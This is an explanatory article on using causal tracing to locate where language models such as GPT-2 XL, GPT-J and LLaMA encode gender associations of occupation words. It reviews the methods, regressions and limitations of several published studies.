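# Causal tracing of gender and occupation associations in language models: which MLP layers and which words

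## How causal tracing is applied to occupation prompts

A language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. After "The nurse is crying because", a large share of the probability often goes to "she". After a similar sentence about a mechanic, more goes to "he". Neither sentence states the person's gender, so the difference has to come from associations the model learned in training.

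Causal tracing is a way to find which internal computations carry a gender association from the occupation word (such as "nurse") to the pronoun. The experimenter damages the input until the preference for one pronoun shrinks, then restores one internal value from an undamaged run and measures how much of the preference returns. Studies of occupation prompts report strong effects in lower layers at the occupation word and in mid-upper layers at the end of the prompt. They disagree about which of these matters, and differences in their procedures bear on the disagreement.

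### The parts of a transformer

The models in these studies are transformers. A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer occupation may take two or three. The occupation's last token is called the *last occupation token*. Information in these models flows only forwards through the text, so this is the earliest position where the model has the whole word. The last token of the prompt, "because" in the example, is the *final token*.

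Each token starts out as a list of numbers, its embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, GPT-J has 28 and the smallest LLaMA model has 32. A layer adds to the list at each position and leaves what was there in place. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this running sum, for token position $i$ after layer $l$, as

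$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The sum $h$ is also called the hidden state. The term $a$ is the output of the layer's attention, which moves information between positions. At position $i$, attention uses the hidden states of that position and all earlier ones. The term $m$ is the output of the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward part), which works within a single position. The MLP multiplies the numbers there by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies the result by a second matrix, and adds the output to the sum at that position.

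The model computes its prediction from the last layer's hidden state at the final token, "because". Only attention can carry information there from "nurse", but MLPs could contribute in at least two ways. MLPs at "nurse" could add gender information to the hidden state before attention moves it, and MLPs at "because" could use the information that arrives to raise the probability of one pronoun. The hidden states at "The" can't contribute in either way, since "The" comes before "nurse" and receives no information about it.

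### What a pronoun reveals

Words can carry gender in two ways, and the pronoun test detects both. "Waitress" and "actress" have a *definitional* gender, which is part of their meaning, so a model that continues "The waitress said that" with "she" is using English correctly. "Nurse" and "lifeguard" have only a *stereotypical* gender, which people associate with the occupation even though the word's meaning doesn't specify one.

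In *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023) quantify the gender associations of professions with ratings that Bolukbasi and colleagues collected from crowd workers. Each profession has one score for definitional gender, which they call "factual", and another for stereotypical gender, both running from −1 for female to 1 for male. "Lifeguard" scores 0 on the definitional scale and 0.6 on the stereotypical one. After "The lifeguard laughed because", LLaMA 7B, the smallest model they used, gives "he" a probability of 26 percent and "she" 11 percent. After "The nurse laughed because", it gives "she" 39 percent and "he" 4 percent.

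The same model gives "he" a probability of 54 percent after "The boy stayed up because". The pronoun alone does not distinguish this case from the lifeguard's, but someone removing the stereotype would want to keep "he" for the boy. Limisiewicz and colleagues therefore fit the difference between the two pronouns' probabilities to both ratings together, which gives separate estimates for stereotypical and factual gender.

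Some of the pronoun gap has nothing to do with the occupation. In the fit, LLaMA 7B favours "he" by about 7 percentage points even for a word that scores zero on both ratings. The verb can also affect the gap. Limisiewicz and colleagues dropped templates with "slept", "was fired", "was promoted" and "yelled" because these pushed the prediction strongly towards "he" whatever the profession, and they found that "cried" favours "she" after allowing for the general tilt towards "he". The verb in "The nurse is crying because" therefore probably adds a little to the prediction of "she". If the experimenter damages only the occupation word, the verb's effect is still present in the damaged run and mostly cancels out in the comparison, but it does not cancel out if the whole sentence is damaged.

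### From professions to facts and back

The method started with a study of gender bias, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues. They borrowed it from a branch of statistics that measures how much of a cause's effect runs through an intermediate step. Their example, taken from Judea Pearl, is a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their illness. The drug therefore affects their health both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin, which is called the *mediator*. Vig and colleagues treated an edit to the prompt as the drug and a component inside the model as the aspirin.

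They replaced the profession with a word that is gendered by definition and goes against the profession's stereotype. After "The nurse said that", the probability of "he" is 3.1 percent and that of "she" is 22.4 percent, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises "he" to 31.5 percent and lowers "she" to 2.4 percent, a ratio of about 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect of a neuron (one number within a hidden state), they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man". To measure the direct effect, they put "man" in the prompt and held the neuron at its "nurse" value.

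The experiment used 2,873 prompts, built from 17 templates and 169 professions, on several sizes of GPT-2. The average total effect was about 112 in GPT-2 small and about 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the association comes from training. The effects also correlated moderately with the crowd workers' ratings, at 0.35 to 0.45 depending on the model, which suggests that the pronoun measure tracks associations people would recognise.

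The neurons with the largest indirect effects were in the embeddings and the first layer, with a smaller rise in the middle layers. This is the earliest answer to where occupation gender is located in the model. But Vig and colleagues intervened on neurons only at the profession word, so they could not have found effects at the end of the prompt. They also looked at neurons of the running sum, which mixes the contributions of attention and MLPs, rather than at MLP outputs. In the longer version of the paper, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), they repeated the analysis with other measures, including the difference between the pronouns' probabilities, and found that the results held up.

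Meng and colleagues then applied the idea to facts, with prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and gave causal tracing the form that later studies of gender use. They traced MLP outputs, attention outputs and whole hidden states at every position, and found an effect in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name. They scrambled the subject's embeddings with random noise instead of writing an edited partner sentence for each prompt. The version with a partner sentence is still used under the name *counterfactual patching*, which inserts activations from a run on a different, well-formed prompt. Both versions keep the input fixed and set one internal value to what it would have been under another input.

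### The three runs

In *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) returned to professions, using the noise version of causal tracing. Their example prompt is "The nurse is crying because".

1. In the *clean run*, the model processes the prompt normally. The experimenter stores every hidden state, attention output and MLP output, and records the probabilities of "she" and "he".

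2. In the *corrupted run*, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings before the first layer and lets the model compute everything else as usual. The noise is large, with a spread of three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. Cai and colleagues describe adding it to every token in the sentence, whereas Limisiewicz and colleagues add it only to the tokens of the occupation word.

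3. In the *corrupted run with restoration*, the model starts from the same noisy embeddings. At one chosen position and layer, the experimenter overwrites the value the model has just computed with the stored value from the clean run. Everything downstream of that point is then computed normally, from a mixture of one clean value and many damaged ones.

The third run has to be repeated for every position and layer of interest. If each word of the nurse prompt is one token, GPT-2 XL needs 240 restorations (5 positions × 48 layers) for the hidden states, and another 240 each for the MLP outputs and the attention outputs.

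Let $g$ be the gap between the two pronouns, here $P(\text{she}) - P(\text{he})$. The *total effect* is what the corruption takes away:

$$\text{TE} = g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}$$

The *indirect effect* of the state at position $i$ and layer $l$ is what comes back on restoring it:

$$\text{IE}_{i,l} = g_{\text{restored}(i,l)} - g_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Averaging over $N$ prompts gives the average total effect and the average indirect effect:

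$$\text{ATE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{TE}^{(n)} \qquad \text{AIE}_{i,l} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{IE}_{i,l}^{(n)}$$

A *site* is a combination of component, range of layers and token position where the indirect effect is high. Prompts differ in length, so position 4 in one does not correspond to position 4 in the next. Limisiewicz and colleagues therefore sort positions into six groups: the first, middle and last tokens of the subject, the first token after it, the further tokens, and the final token.

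Averaging results across prompts can hide differences between them. In their work on facts, Meng and colleagues found that restoring the best block of MLP outputs for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer from about 8.5 percent to 23.6 percent on average, while restoring the best fixed location for all prompts raised it to only 15.0 percent. Picking the best of many noisy results always overstates the effect somewhat, but the decisive location probably also varies from prompt to prompt.

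Cai and colleagues define the gap as the absolute value, $|P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she})|$, while Limisiewicz and colleagues keep the sign. With the absolute value, female-stereotyped and male-stereotyped professions can be averaged together without cancelling out. However, the direction of the preference is lost, so if corruption turned a lean of 0.10 towards "she" into a lean of 0.10 towards "he", the total effect would be zero.

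### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in the clean run of "The nurse is crying because" the model gives "she" a probability of 0.50 and "he" 0.10, so the gap is 0.40. Adding noise to "nurse" reduces the gap to 0.05, so the total effect is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. If the experimenter then restores the hidden state at "nurse" after layer 5, the gap rises to 0.25, so the indirect effect of that state is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20.

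Raw indirect effects are hard to compare across prompts, because when a prompt's total effect is small, there is little to recover. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) divides the indirect effect by the total effect, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. For the nurse example, this gives 0.20/0.35, or about 0.57.

Indirect effects overlap, so that figure does not mean that 57 percent of the association sits at layer 5 and 43 percent elsewhere. Restoring the state at "nurse" after layer 6 might also return 0.20, and it would mostly be the same 0.20, because the running sum after layer 6 contains everything that was in it after layer 5. Across a whole grid, indirect effects can add up to many times the total effect. They can also be negative, if restoring a state pushes the gap down further.

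Two corners of the grid are high by construction. Restoring the hidden state at the final token after the last layer returns the full 0.35, since the model computes its prediction from that state alone. If "nurse" is a single token and the only one with added noise, restoring its embedding also returns the full 0.35, since this removes the noise. The useful information in a hidden-state trace is the layer at which the effect first appears at the final token and the layer at which it fades at the occupation word.

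The corrupted gap of 0.05 is also ambiguous. If the probabilities are 0.30 for "she" and 0.25 for "he", the noise has removed most of the gender preference. If they are 0.0625 and 0.0125, "she" is still five times as likely as "he", as in the clean run, and the noise has only made both pronouns less likely. Restoring a state that encodes that the subject is a person would then widen the gap without adding any information about gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues acknowledge this risk, noting that stronger noise than theirs might delete the information that the subject is a person. The ratio that Vig and colleagues used would not change in this second case.

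### Restoring several layers at once

Meng and colleagues found that restoring the output of a single MLP, or of one layer's attention, had almost no effect. They concluded that the decisive information builds up over several layers, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. For a window centred on layer $l$, they restored the clean MLP outputs of layers $l-4$ to $l+5$ at one position, shortened the window where it ran past the end of the stack, and plotted the result at layer $l$. Cai and colleagues do the same for gender, and *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up to the work on facts, uses ten-layer windows on GPT-J. Hase and colleagues use five layers by default, while Limisiewicz and colleagues describe restoring one layer's MLP output at a time.

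Restoring a window of MLP outputs repairs less than restoring a hidden state, which replaces the entire running sum at that position, including everything the lower layers added. With an MLP window, only the ten terms those MLPs add to the sum are clean, and the damage already in the sum remains.

Using a window of layers also makes the location of an effect less precise. A peak at layer 17 means that something between layers 13 and 22 matters. Ten layers are about a fifth of GPT-2 XL but more than a third of GPT-J, so a "lower-layer" peak in GPT-J can reflect a large part of the model. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared windows with the sum of single-layer effects over the same layers and found that windows gave more pronounced peaks. Because the model is not linear, restoring ten layers together can have a larger effect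 than the sum of restoring each one separately. A tall peak from a window is therefore weak evidence that any single layer in it has a large effect.

### Holding the MLPs at their corrupted values

Suppose restoring the hidden state at "nurse" after layer 5 recovers much of the gap. The state might already contain the gender association, which attention later moves to the end of the prompt, or it might contain only the word's identity, from which MLPs in later layers compute the association. An ordinary trace gives the same result in either case.

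Meng and colleagues devised a test that separates the effect of the MLPs from that of attention. The experimenter first stores the MLP outputs at the chosen position from the corrupted run, then restores the state as before while holding all later MLPs at that position to their stored outputs. The restored state can still affect the prediction through attention, but it can no longer change those MLPs' outputs. If the indirect effect collapses, it was passing through those MLPs.

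Suppose, again with invented numbers, that restoring "nurse" after layer 5 recovers 0.20 normally and 0.04 with the MLPs held fixed. Then 0.16 of the effect depends on later MLPs at that position. If restoring the state after layer 30 recovers 0.18 normally and 0.17 with the MLPs held fixed, the MLPs had already made almost all of their contribution by that layer. Cai and colleagues ran this test on gender.

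Some of that pattern would appear simply because earlier states have more MLPs ahead of them. In a 48-layer model, a state restored after the fifth layer has 43 MLPs ahead of it, while one restored after the fortieth has eight, so holding the MLPs at their corrupted outputs interferes far more with the early state. Holding the attention outputs instead is a natural control, because the number of attention modules ahead shrinks in the same way. For facts, Meng and colleagues saw no comparable drop when they held attention, which makes it hard to attribute the MLP result to the number of remaining layers. Even with this control, the test combines a clean state with corrupted MLP outputs, which never happens in normal use, so the model's behaviour under these conditions may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

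### What a high indirect effect shows

A high indirect effect shows that restoring one state is *sufficient* to recover some of the output, on this prompt and under this kind of corruption, but not that the state is *necessary*. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain this distinction in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, where activation patching means overwriting a model's internal values with values from another run. Causal tracing is a form of *denoising*, which puts a clean value into a corrupted run and tests sufficiency. *Noising* puts a corrupted value into a clean run and tests whether the clean value is necessary. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting models that score other models' answers, makes the same distinction and uses noising by default.

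The two tests can give opposite answers. If MLPs at "nurse" and MLPs at "because" can each produce the preference for "she" on their own, restoring either set in a corrupted run brings the gap back, so both look important. But corrupting either set in a clean run leaves the gap unchanged, because the other set still produces the preference. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that become active when others fail, and they cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70 percent of the lost contribution.

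Causal tracing can also miss components that contribute to the output. If the output depends on two components together, restoring one while the other stays corrupted does nothing to recover the output, so both have a low indirect effect.

A high effect also does not show that the association is *stored* at the restored location. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a component restored in one layer was computed from clean versions of everything in the layers below it. A clean hidden state at layer 20 may only pass along what the first five layers computed. The same is true of a clean MLP output, since the MLP computed it from a clean input. Holding the MLPs fixed narrows down the route an effect takes, but does not identify the weights that a change of training data, or an edit, would have to alter. Hase and colleagues compared tracing results with the success of edits to factual knowledge.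 They take tracing to show where a model's representations carry information as it processes a prompt, and they treat where best to intervene to change the output as a separate question.

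## GPT-2 XL and GPT-J: a lower-layer site at the occupation word

Cai and colleagues traced 1,000 sentences containing occupation words in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two models of very different depths. They added noise to every token, measured the absolute gap between the pronouns, and used ten-layer windows for the MLP and attention outputs.

### Where the pronoun gap returns

On average, the noise shrank the gap between the pronouns by 0.229 in GPT-2 XL and by 0.354 in GPT-J. Restoring a clean hidden state recovered the most of this gap in the bottom layers at the last occupation token ("nurse") and in the top layers at the final token ("because"). When Cai and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately, they found high indirect effects for the MLPs at the occupation word and for attention at the final token.

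| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 28 |
| Average total effect | 0.229 | 0.354 |
| Share of the model in a ten-layer window | 21% | 36% |
| Bottom MLPs at the last occupation token | high effect | high effect, more pronounced |
| Top attention at the final token | high effect | high effect, more pronounced |
| Upper MLPs | some effect, for example at layer 35 | none mentioned |

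Cai and colleagues regard the attention result as nothing new, since those layers are close to the output. Some attention layers at "because" had to matter, since only attention can carry information there from "nurse". The MLP result is more informative. The traces suggest that MLPs at "nurse" do some of the work of computing the gender before attention moves information to the end of the prompt. Attention could instead have carried the embedding of "nurse" straight to the end and left the MLPs there to compute the gender.

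In their discussion, Cai and colleagues call the sites "bottom" and "top" and name only one traced layer, layer 35. The layers they later chose for editing roughly indicate what they mean. In GPT-J, they took layers 3 to 8 as the bottom and 21 to 26 as the top. As *relative depth* (a layer's index divided by the number of layers), the bottom runs from about 0.1 to 0.3 and the top from 0.75 to 0.93. The traces are too coarse to support boundaries this sharp, because a window centred on layer 5 of GPT-J covers layers 1 to 10.

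Layer 35 of GPT-2 XL is also the centre of a window, which runs from layer 31 to layer 40. Cai and colleagues do not say at which token this effect occurs. It is most likely the final token, since an MLP in such a late layer at "nurse" can affect the prediction only through attention in the few remaining layers. If so, GPT-2 XL also uses MLPs at the end of the prompt, which act on the gender information after attention has moved it there.

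The contrast between the models may be smaller than it looks. The total effect is about 55 percent larger in GPT-J than in GPT-2 XL, so a site that restored the same fraction of the gap in both models would have a raw indirect effect about 55 percent larger in GPT-J. Each window also restores a larger share of GPT-J's layers. Either difference could make GPT-J's sites look more pronounced even if the two models handled gender in the same way. Dividing each indirect effect by the total effect would correct for the first difference but not the second.

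### What happens when the MLPs are held fixed

Cai and colleagues then repeated the hidden-state restorations with the MLP outputs fixed at their values from the corrupted run. Restoring hidden states in the bottom layers lost its effect, while restoring those in the top layers kept most of its effect. They conclude that the bottom MLPs generate the gender bias.

The collapse in the bottom layers implies that MLPs must process a clean hidden state from those layers before it contains gender in a form that attention can pass on to the pronoun.

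The stability in the top layers is weaker evidence, because it would appear under many different accounts of where gender comes from. At the occupation word, hidden states in the top layers had little effect to begin with, so their effect could not fall much. At the final token, few MLPs remain above the restored state, so holding them fixed can't change much.

The test result is compatible with the earlier finding by Vig and colleagues that neuron effects were largest in the embeddings and the first layer. When they changed a neuron at the profession word, all the later layers, including the MLPs, could change in response, so a change to the embedding could have had its effect through those MLPs. Their finding therefore does not establish that the embedding of "nurse" already contains the association and that later MLPs add little.

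In their figure captions, Cai and colleagues also mention the control for the held-MLP test, which holds the attention outputs fixed instead, but they discuss only the MLP version. Comparing the two would strengthen the conclusion about MLPs.

### The two-step account

To explain these results, Cai and colleagues propose that MLPs in the bottom layers add gender information at the occupation word, and that attention in the top layers then carries it to the end of the prompt, where it affects the choice of pronoun. Meng and colleagues had proposed a similar account for facts.

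The high indirect effect of the bottom MLPs at the last occupation token and the collapse when the MLPs are held fixed both support the first step. These measurements show that MLPs at the occupation word contribute something the pronoun prediction depends on in a corrupted run, but not that this contribution is gender. The MLPs might instead build a general representation of what a nurse is, from which later layers derive the gender. Or they might contribute only the information that the subject is a person.

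The last possibility matters because GPT-J has a large pronoun gap even for words without a gender stereotype. On template sentences such as "The student said that", Cai and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.163 for ten occupation words labelled neutral and 0.234 for the gendered ones. So much of the gap probably reflects a general preference for "he" over "she". Restoring the information that the subject is a person could bring back that part of the gap without restoring any stereotype.

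When Cai and colleagues evaluate their edits, they report both the difference between the two pronouns' probabilities and their sum. They do not report the sum for the traces, where it could have helped to settle this. If restoring the bottom MLPs increased the difference but left the sum unchanged, the MLPs would have to be contributing something specific to gender. If the sum rose in proportion to the difference, they might only be making pronouns more likely.

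The evidence for the second step is the high indirect effect of attention at the final token. This shows that attention in the top layers delivers information that affects the pronoun, but not where that information comes from. In "The nurse is crying because", attention could read it directly from "nurse", or lower layers could first copy it to "is" or "crying". With noise on every token, the restored attention output also includes whatever the verb contributes.

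Some evidence suggests that neighbouring words are involved. Vig and colleagues studied attention in sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the pronoun could refer to either person. In an example they show for GPT-2 XL, the three attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention) with the largest effects all attended mainly to words following one of the two people, rather than to the person. These heads were in layers 16 and 17, well below the top. The task is different because the prompt already contains the pronoun, so the layers need not match. Still, the example shows that information about a person can be available at later words.

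A direct test would block attention from the final token to the occupation word and measure how much of the gap disappears. Cai and colleagues do not describe such a test for gender, though they cite similar experiments by Geva and colleagues, who disabled parts of the attention mechanism while a model recalled facts. Cai and colleagues also edited the bottom, middle and top layers in turn, but this gives evidence about the MLPs rather than the route that attention takes.

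### The occupation words

The list of occupations has 299 words, 269 labelled male and 30 labelled female. Cai and colleagues took it from the material that Vig and colleagues published with their study. Vig and colleagues used only 169 words themselves, probably because they dropped every word that the GPT-2 tokenizer splits into pieces.

If the 1,000 traced sentences follow the proportions of the list, about 900 contain a male-labelled occupation and about 100 a female-labelled one. "Nurse", the standard example, would then be in the minority, and its stereotype is unusually strong. The label depends on whether a word's rating is above or below zero, so it covers mild associations as well as strong ones. For example, Vig and colleagues label "author", "researcher" and "worker" as male, and "observer" and "planner" as female.

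An average over such a list mostly describes the male words, and the female words may behave differently. For GPT-2 XL, Vig and colleagues report average total effects of 255 for female professions and 89 for male ones on their ratio measure, and they suggest that people see women's professions more narrowly. These two labels may be swapped, because the average over all words is 225, as expected if about 82 percent of the words were in the group with the larger effect, and about 82 percent of the gendered words in their list are male. Either way, the effects differ almost threefold, and Cai and colleagues report no separate traces for male and female words.

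The list may also mix stereotyped occupations with words that are gendered by definition. Vig and colleagues' shorter list includes "actress", "nun" and "waitress", which they left out when they calculated total effects. Cai and colleagues do not mention leaving such words out. When Vig and colleagues put "woman", which is also gendered by definition, into their 17 templates, "she" was on average about 17 times as likely as "he", so even a few such words could raise the averages noticeably. More importantly, we can't tell from a trace that includes them whether the bottom MLPs handle stereotypes, ordinary word meaning or both.

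### Whether the traced sentences were selected

To edit their models, Cai and colleagues needed many sentences with a strong gender preference, so they had the model write them:

1. They gave the model the words "The" and an occupation, and let it complete the sentence 6,000 times at each of four lengths, from 8 to 11.

2. At each length, they kept the 500 sentences with the highest perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. This is a surprising choice, since it favours the least natural sentences.

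3. From those 500, they kept the five with the largest gap between "he" and "she" as the next word.

This leaves 20 sentences for each occupation out of 24,000, or one in 1,200. For all 299 occupations, it gives 5,980 sentences.

Cai and colleagues do not say whether the 1,000 traced sentences come from this set, though they call them "biased sentences", which is consistent with that. Their example in the method description, "The nurse is crying because", is shorter than any of the generated sentences and looks more like a template, but it may be only an illustration.

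The reported numbers provide better evidence. Because an absolute gap can't be negative, the average clean gap must be at least as large as the average total effect:

$$\overline{g}_{\text{clean}} = \text{ATE} + \overline{g}_{\text{corrupted}} \geq \text{ATE}$$

For GPT-J, this means that the traced sentences had an average gap of at least 0.354. That is at least one and a half times the average gap on the plain template sentences, which was 0.234 with the same 299 occupations. The traced sentences therefore can't be a random sample of the templates. The simplest explanation is that Cai and colleagues picked them for their large gap, either from the generated set or in some similar way. Cai and colleagues give no template average for GPT-2 XL, so the same check isn't possible for that model.

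### What selection does to the averages

Choosing sentences by the outcome makes the total effects larger than they would be for ordinary sentences, and probably the indirect effects too. The figures of 0.229 and 0.354 are therefore not reliable estimates of the typical strength of gender associations in these models. They also don't establish that GPT-J has stronger associations than GPT-2 XL, because if each model generated its own sentences, part of the difference comes from the sentences.

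The gap after a sentence depends on both the occupation and the rest of the sentence, and selection also changes how much each contributes. Out of thousands of completions for "The mechanic", those with the largest gap will mostly be ones where the rest of the sentence also favours "he". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the occupation contributes 0.20 to the gap and the rest of the sentence adds or subtracts up to 0.30. The selected sentences would then have gaps close to 0.50, and more than half of that would come from words other than "mechanic".

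Some of the selected sentences could contain a gendered word. A completion such as "The nurse told her husband that" would score highly, and the procedure as described does not filter it out. Attention at the final token could then pick up the gender from "her", and the trace would show a high attention effect in the top layers whether or not the model used the stereotype about nurses. This makes the evidence for the second step of the account weaker than the evidence for the first.

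The effect at the occupation word is harder to attribute to selection or to gendered words elsewhere in the sentence. If those words produced most of the gap, restoring MLPs at their positions should matter most, and the effect should not concentrate at the last occupation token. Selection can inflate the peak, but it doesn't obviously explain why the peak appears in the bottom layers at that token.

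The way Cai and colleagues chose their sentences limits how far their result applies. Meng and colleagues also selected their prompts, tracing only facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly. This is reasonable for facts, since if the model gets a landmark's location wrong, there is no knowledge of it to trace. But a weak gender preference is as much a part of the model's behaviour as a strong one, and traces of the strongest cases may not describe it. Later studies with other sentences and models, including *BiasEdit* (2025) for GPT-2 medium and *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) for LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, also point to MLPs in the lower layers, so the lower-layer result probably doesn't depend on Cai and colleagues' choice of sentences.

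## LLaMA: one site at the occupation word and another at the end of the prompt

Cai and colleagues found strong MLP effects at the occupation word but mainly attention effects at the end of the prompt. Limisiewicz and colleagues traced LLaMA, a family of openly available models from Meta, and found MLP effects in both places, in the lowest layers at the occupation word and in the mid-upper layers at the final token.

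The second site, which the trace shows in the mid-upper layers at the end of the prompt, is much better known. In their abstract, Limisiewicz and colleagues name only these layers and give no token position, so a reader could easily conclude that the layers matter at the occupation word.

### The prompts and the noise

The prompts put a profession into short templates. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025), a follow-up study, lists eleven templates, including "The X laughed because", "The X went home because" and "The X said that". All end in "because" or "that", so the final token has no gender of its own.

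Limisiewicz and colleagues kept these templates after dropping the ones with strongly male-leaning verbs. They give the cut-off as an average lean towards "he" of 0.8 percent, but probably meant 8 percent, since LLaMA 7B leans towards "he" by about 7 percentage points on the templates they kept, even for a word with no gender rating.

They also split the professions into two sets. The training set, which they used to edit the model, contains no profession with a clear definitional gender. The test set contains every profession whose definitional rating is above 0.25 in either direction, plus a fifth of the others. Mapping definitional gender requires tracing words that have one, so the tracing must include professions from the test set. In *Dual Debiasing*, the training set has 219 professions. If the 2023 split was the same, the test set had only about 55 professions without a clear definitional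 gender.

They added noise only to the profession's tokens and chose the strength of the noise by plotting the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" at different levels. With less noise, some of the stereotype remained.

Corrupting only the profession word makes effects at the end of the prompt easier to interpret. In "The lifeguard laughed because", the embeddings of "laughed" and "because" are the same in the clean and corrupted runs. So an MLP output at "because" can differ between the runs only because of information that attention carried, directly or indirectly, from "lifeguard". If restoring that output changes the pronoun gap, the change must come from the profession.

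### The regression

Written out, the regression that Limisiewicz and colleagues fit to the signed gap $y = P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she})$ is

$$y = a_s \cdot x_s + a_f \cdot x_f + b$$

Here $x_s$ is the profession's stereotypical rating and $x_f$ its definitional rating, both from −1 (female) to 1 (male). Each slope, $a_s$ or $a_f$, is the change in the gap when the corresponding rating rises by one point and the other stays the same. The intercept $b$ is the gap the fit predicts for a profession that scores zero on both.

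For LLaMA 7B, the fitted values are $a_s = 0.235$, $a_f = 0.320$ and $b = 0.072$. "Lifeguard" has $x_s = 0.6$ and $x_f = 0$, so the predicted gap is

$$0.235 \times 0.6 + 0.320 \times 0 + 0.072 = 0.213$$

About a third of the predicted gap is the intercept, which doesn't depend on the occupation. The actual gap after "The lifeguard laughed because" is 0.26 − 0.11 = 0.15, somewhat smaller than predicted.

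The fit does worse on "nurse". On their conference poster, Limisiewicz and colleagues give "nurse" a stereotypical rating of −0.9. If we treat its definitional rating as zero, the predicted gap is −0.14, but the actual gap after "The nurse laughed because" is 0.04 − 0.39 = −0.35. The regression describes how the gap changes on average across many professions, so it can be far off for any one of them.

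Because of the intercept, a word with no definitional gender needs a stereotypical rating of about −0.31 before the fit predicts equal probabilities for "he" and "she". A profession that people consider mildly female would still get a slightly higher probability for "he" than for "she".

The coefficients are similar across model sizes. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz and colleagues add three later models but do not report their $R^2$, the share of the variation in the gap that the fit accounts for.

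| Model | $a_s$ | $a_f$ | $b$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.235 | 0.320 | 0.072 | 0.494 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.270 | 0.351 | 0.070 | 0.541 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.265 | 0.343 | 0.092 | 0.499 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.249 | 0.316 | 0.095 | 0.490 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 | 0.311 | 0.090 | – |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 | 0.322 | 0.097 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.333 | 0.082 | – |

In all seven models, a one-point difference in definitional rating changes the gap more than a one-point difference in stereotypical rating. We would hope for this from a model that has learned English, but the stereotypical slope is still about three quarters of the definitional one.

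The two ratings account for about half of the variation in the gap. Some of the rest must come from the verbs, and some from how likely the model is to use a pronoun at all. The $R^2$ is also a poor measure of the effect of stereotypes alone, because the test set includes all the words that are clearly gendered by definition, and these produce some of the largest gaps.

The slope $a_s$ measures only one way in which a stereotype can affect a model. Limisiewicz and colleagues also ran WinoBias, a test of whether a model can tell which of two professions a pronoun refers to. LLaMA 7B has the smallest stereotypical slope of the four original models but the largest WinoBias gap. Its accuracy is 40.3 percentage points higher when the correct answer fits the stereotype than when it doesn't, compared with a gap of about 36 points for the others. The traces use the pronoun gap, so the sites found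 this way may not be the ones that matter for WinoBias.

### Separate maps for the two kinds of gender

Instead of averaging the indirect effects over prompts, Limisiewicz and colleagues fit them to the two ratings, with a separate regression for every combination of layer and position group:

$$\text{IE}_{i,l} \approx a_s^{(i,l)} \cdot x_s + a_f^{(i,l)} \cdot x_f + b^{(i,l)}$$

This produces three maps of the model, which show where restoring an MLP brings back the stereotypical slope, the definitional slope, and the general lean towards "he", respectively.

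A small example with invented effects shows how a slope can detect what an average misses. "Mechanic" has a stereotypical rating of 0.6 and "nurse" one of −0.9, and we treat both as having no definitional gender. Suppose that restoring one MLP output moves the gap by +0.030 for "mechanic" and by −0.045 for "nurse". The average effect is −0.0075, which looks like almost nothing. But the effects point in opposite directions, as the stereotypes do, and the slope is

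$$a_s^{(i,l)} = \frac{0.030 - (-0.045)}{0.6 - (-0.9)} = 0.05$$

The intercept is zero, so this MLP contributes to the stereotype but not to the general preference for "he". The absolute gap that Cai and colleagues used also avoids the cancellation, but it can't separate these two contributions.

The slopes are also easy to relate to the clean model. Least-squares fitting is linear in the quantity being fitted, so with the same prompts, the slope of a difference is the difference of the slopes:

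$$a_s^{(i,l)} = a_s^{\text{restored}(i,l)} - a_s^{\text{corrupted}}$$

A value of 0.05 in LLaMA 7B would mean that restoring this one MLP output recovers 0.05 of the stereotypical slope, which is 0.235 in the clean model. Fitting the restored gap itself instead of the indirect effect would make little difference, since the map would change only by a constant.

In Cai and colleagues' traces, restoring only the information that the subject is a person could look like restoring a stereotype. The regression partly solves this problem. In LLaMA, that information should bring back the general lean towards "he", so it should appear mostly in the intercept map. It could still raise the two slopes if the noise left some gender information behind, although the noise level was meant to prevent this.

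This separation requires the two ratings to differ enough. If professions with a male definitional rating also tend to have a male stereotypical rating, the data provide little basis for dividing an effect between the two, and a small change in the word list could change how the regression divides it.

### The two sites in LLaMA 7B

LLaMA 7B has 32 layers, numbered from 0. Limisiewicz and colleagues report the best fit for MLPs in two regions:

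- layers 0–5 at the occupation word
- layers 18–25 at the final token.

As relative depth, the first region runs from 0 to about 0.16 and the second from about 0.56 to 0.78.

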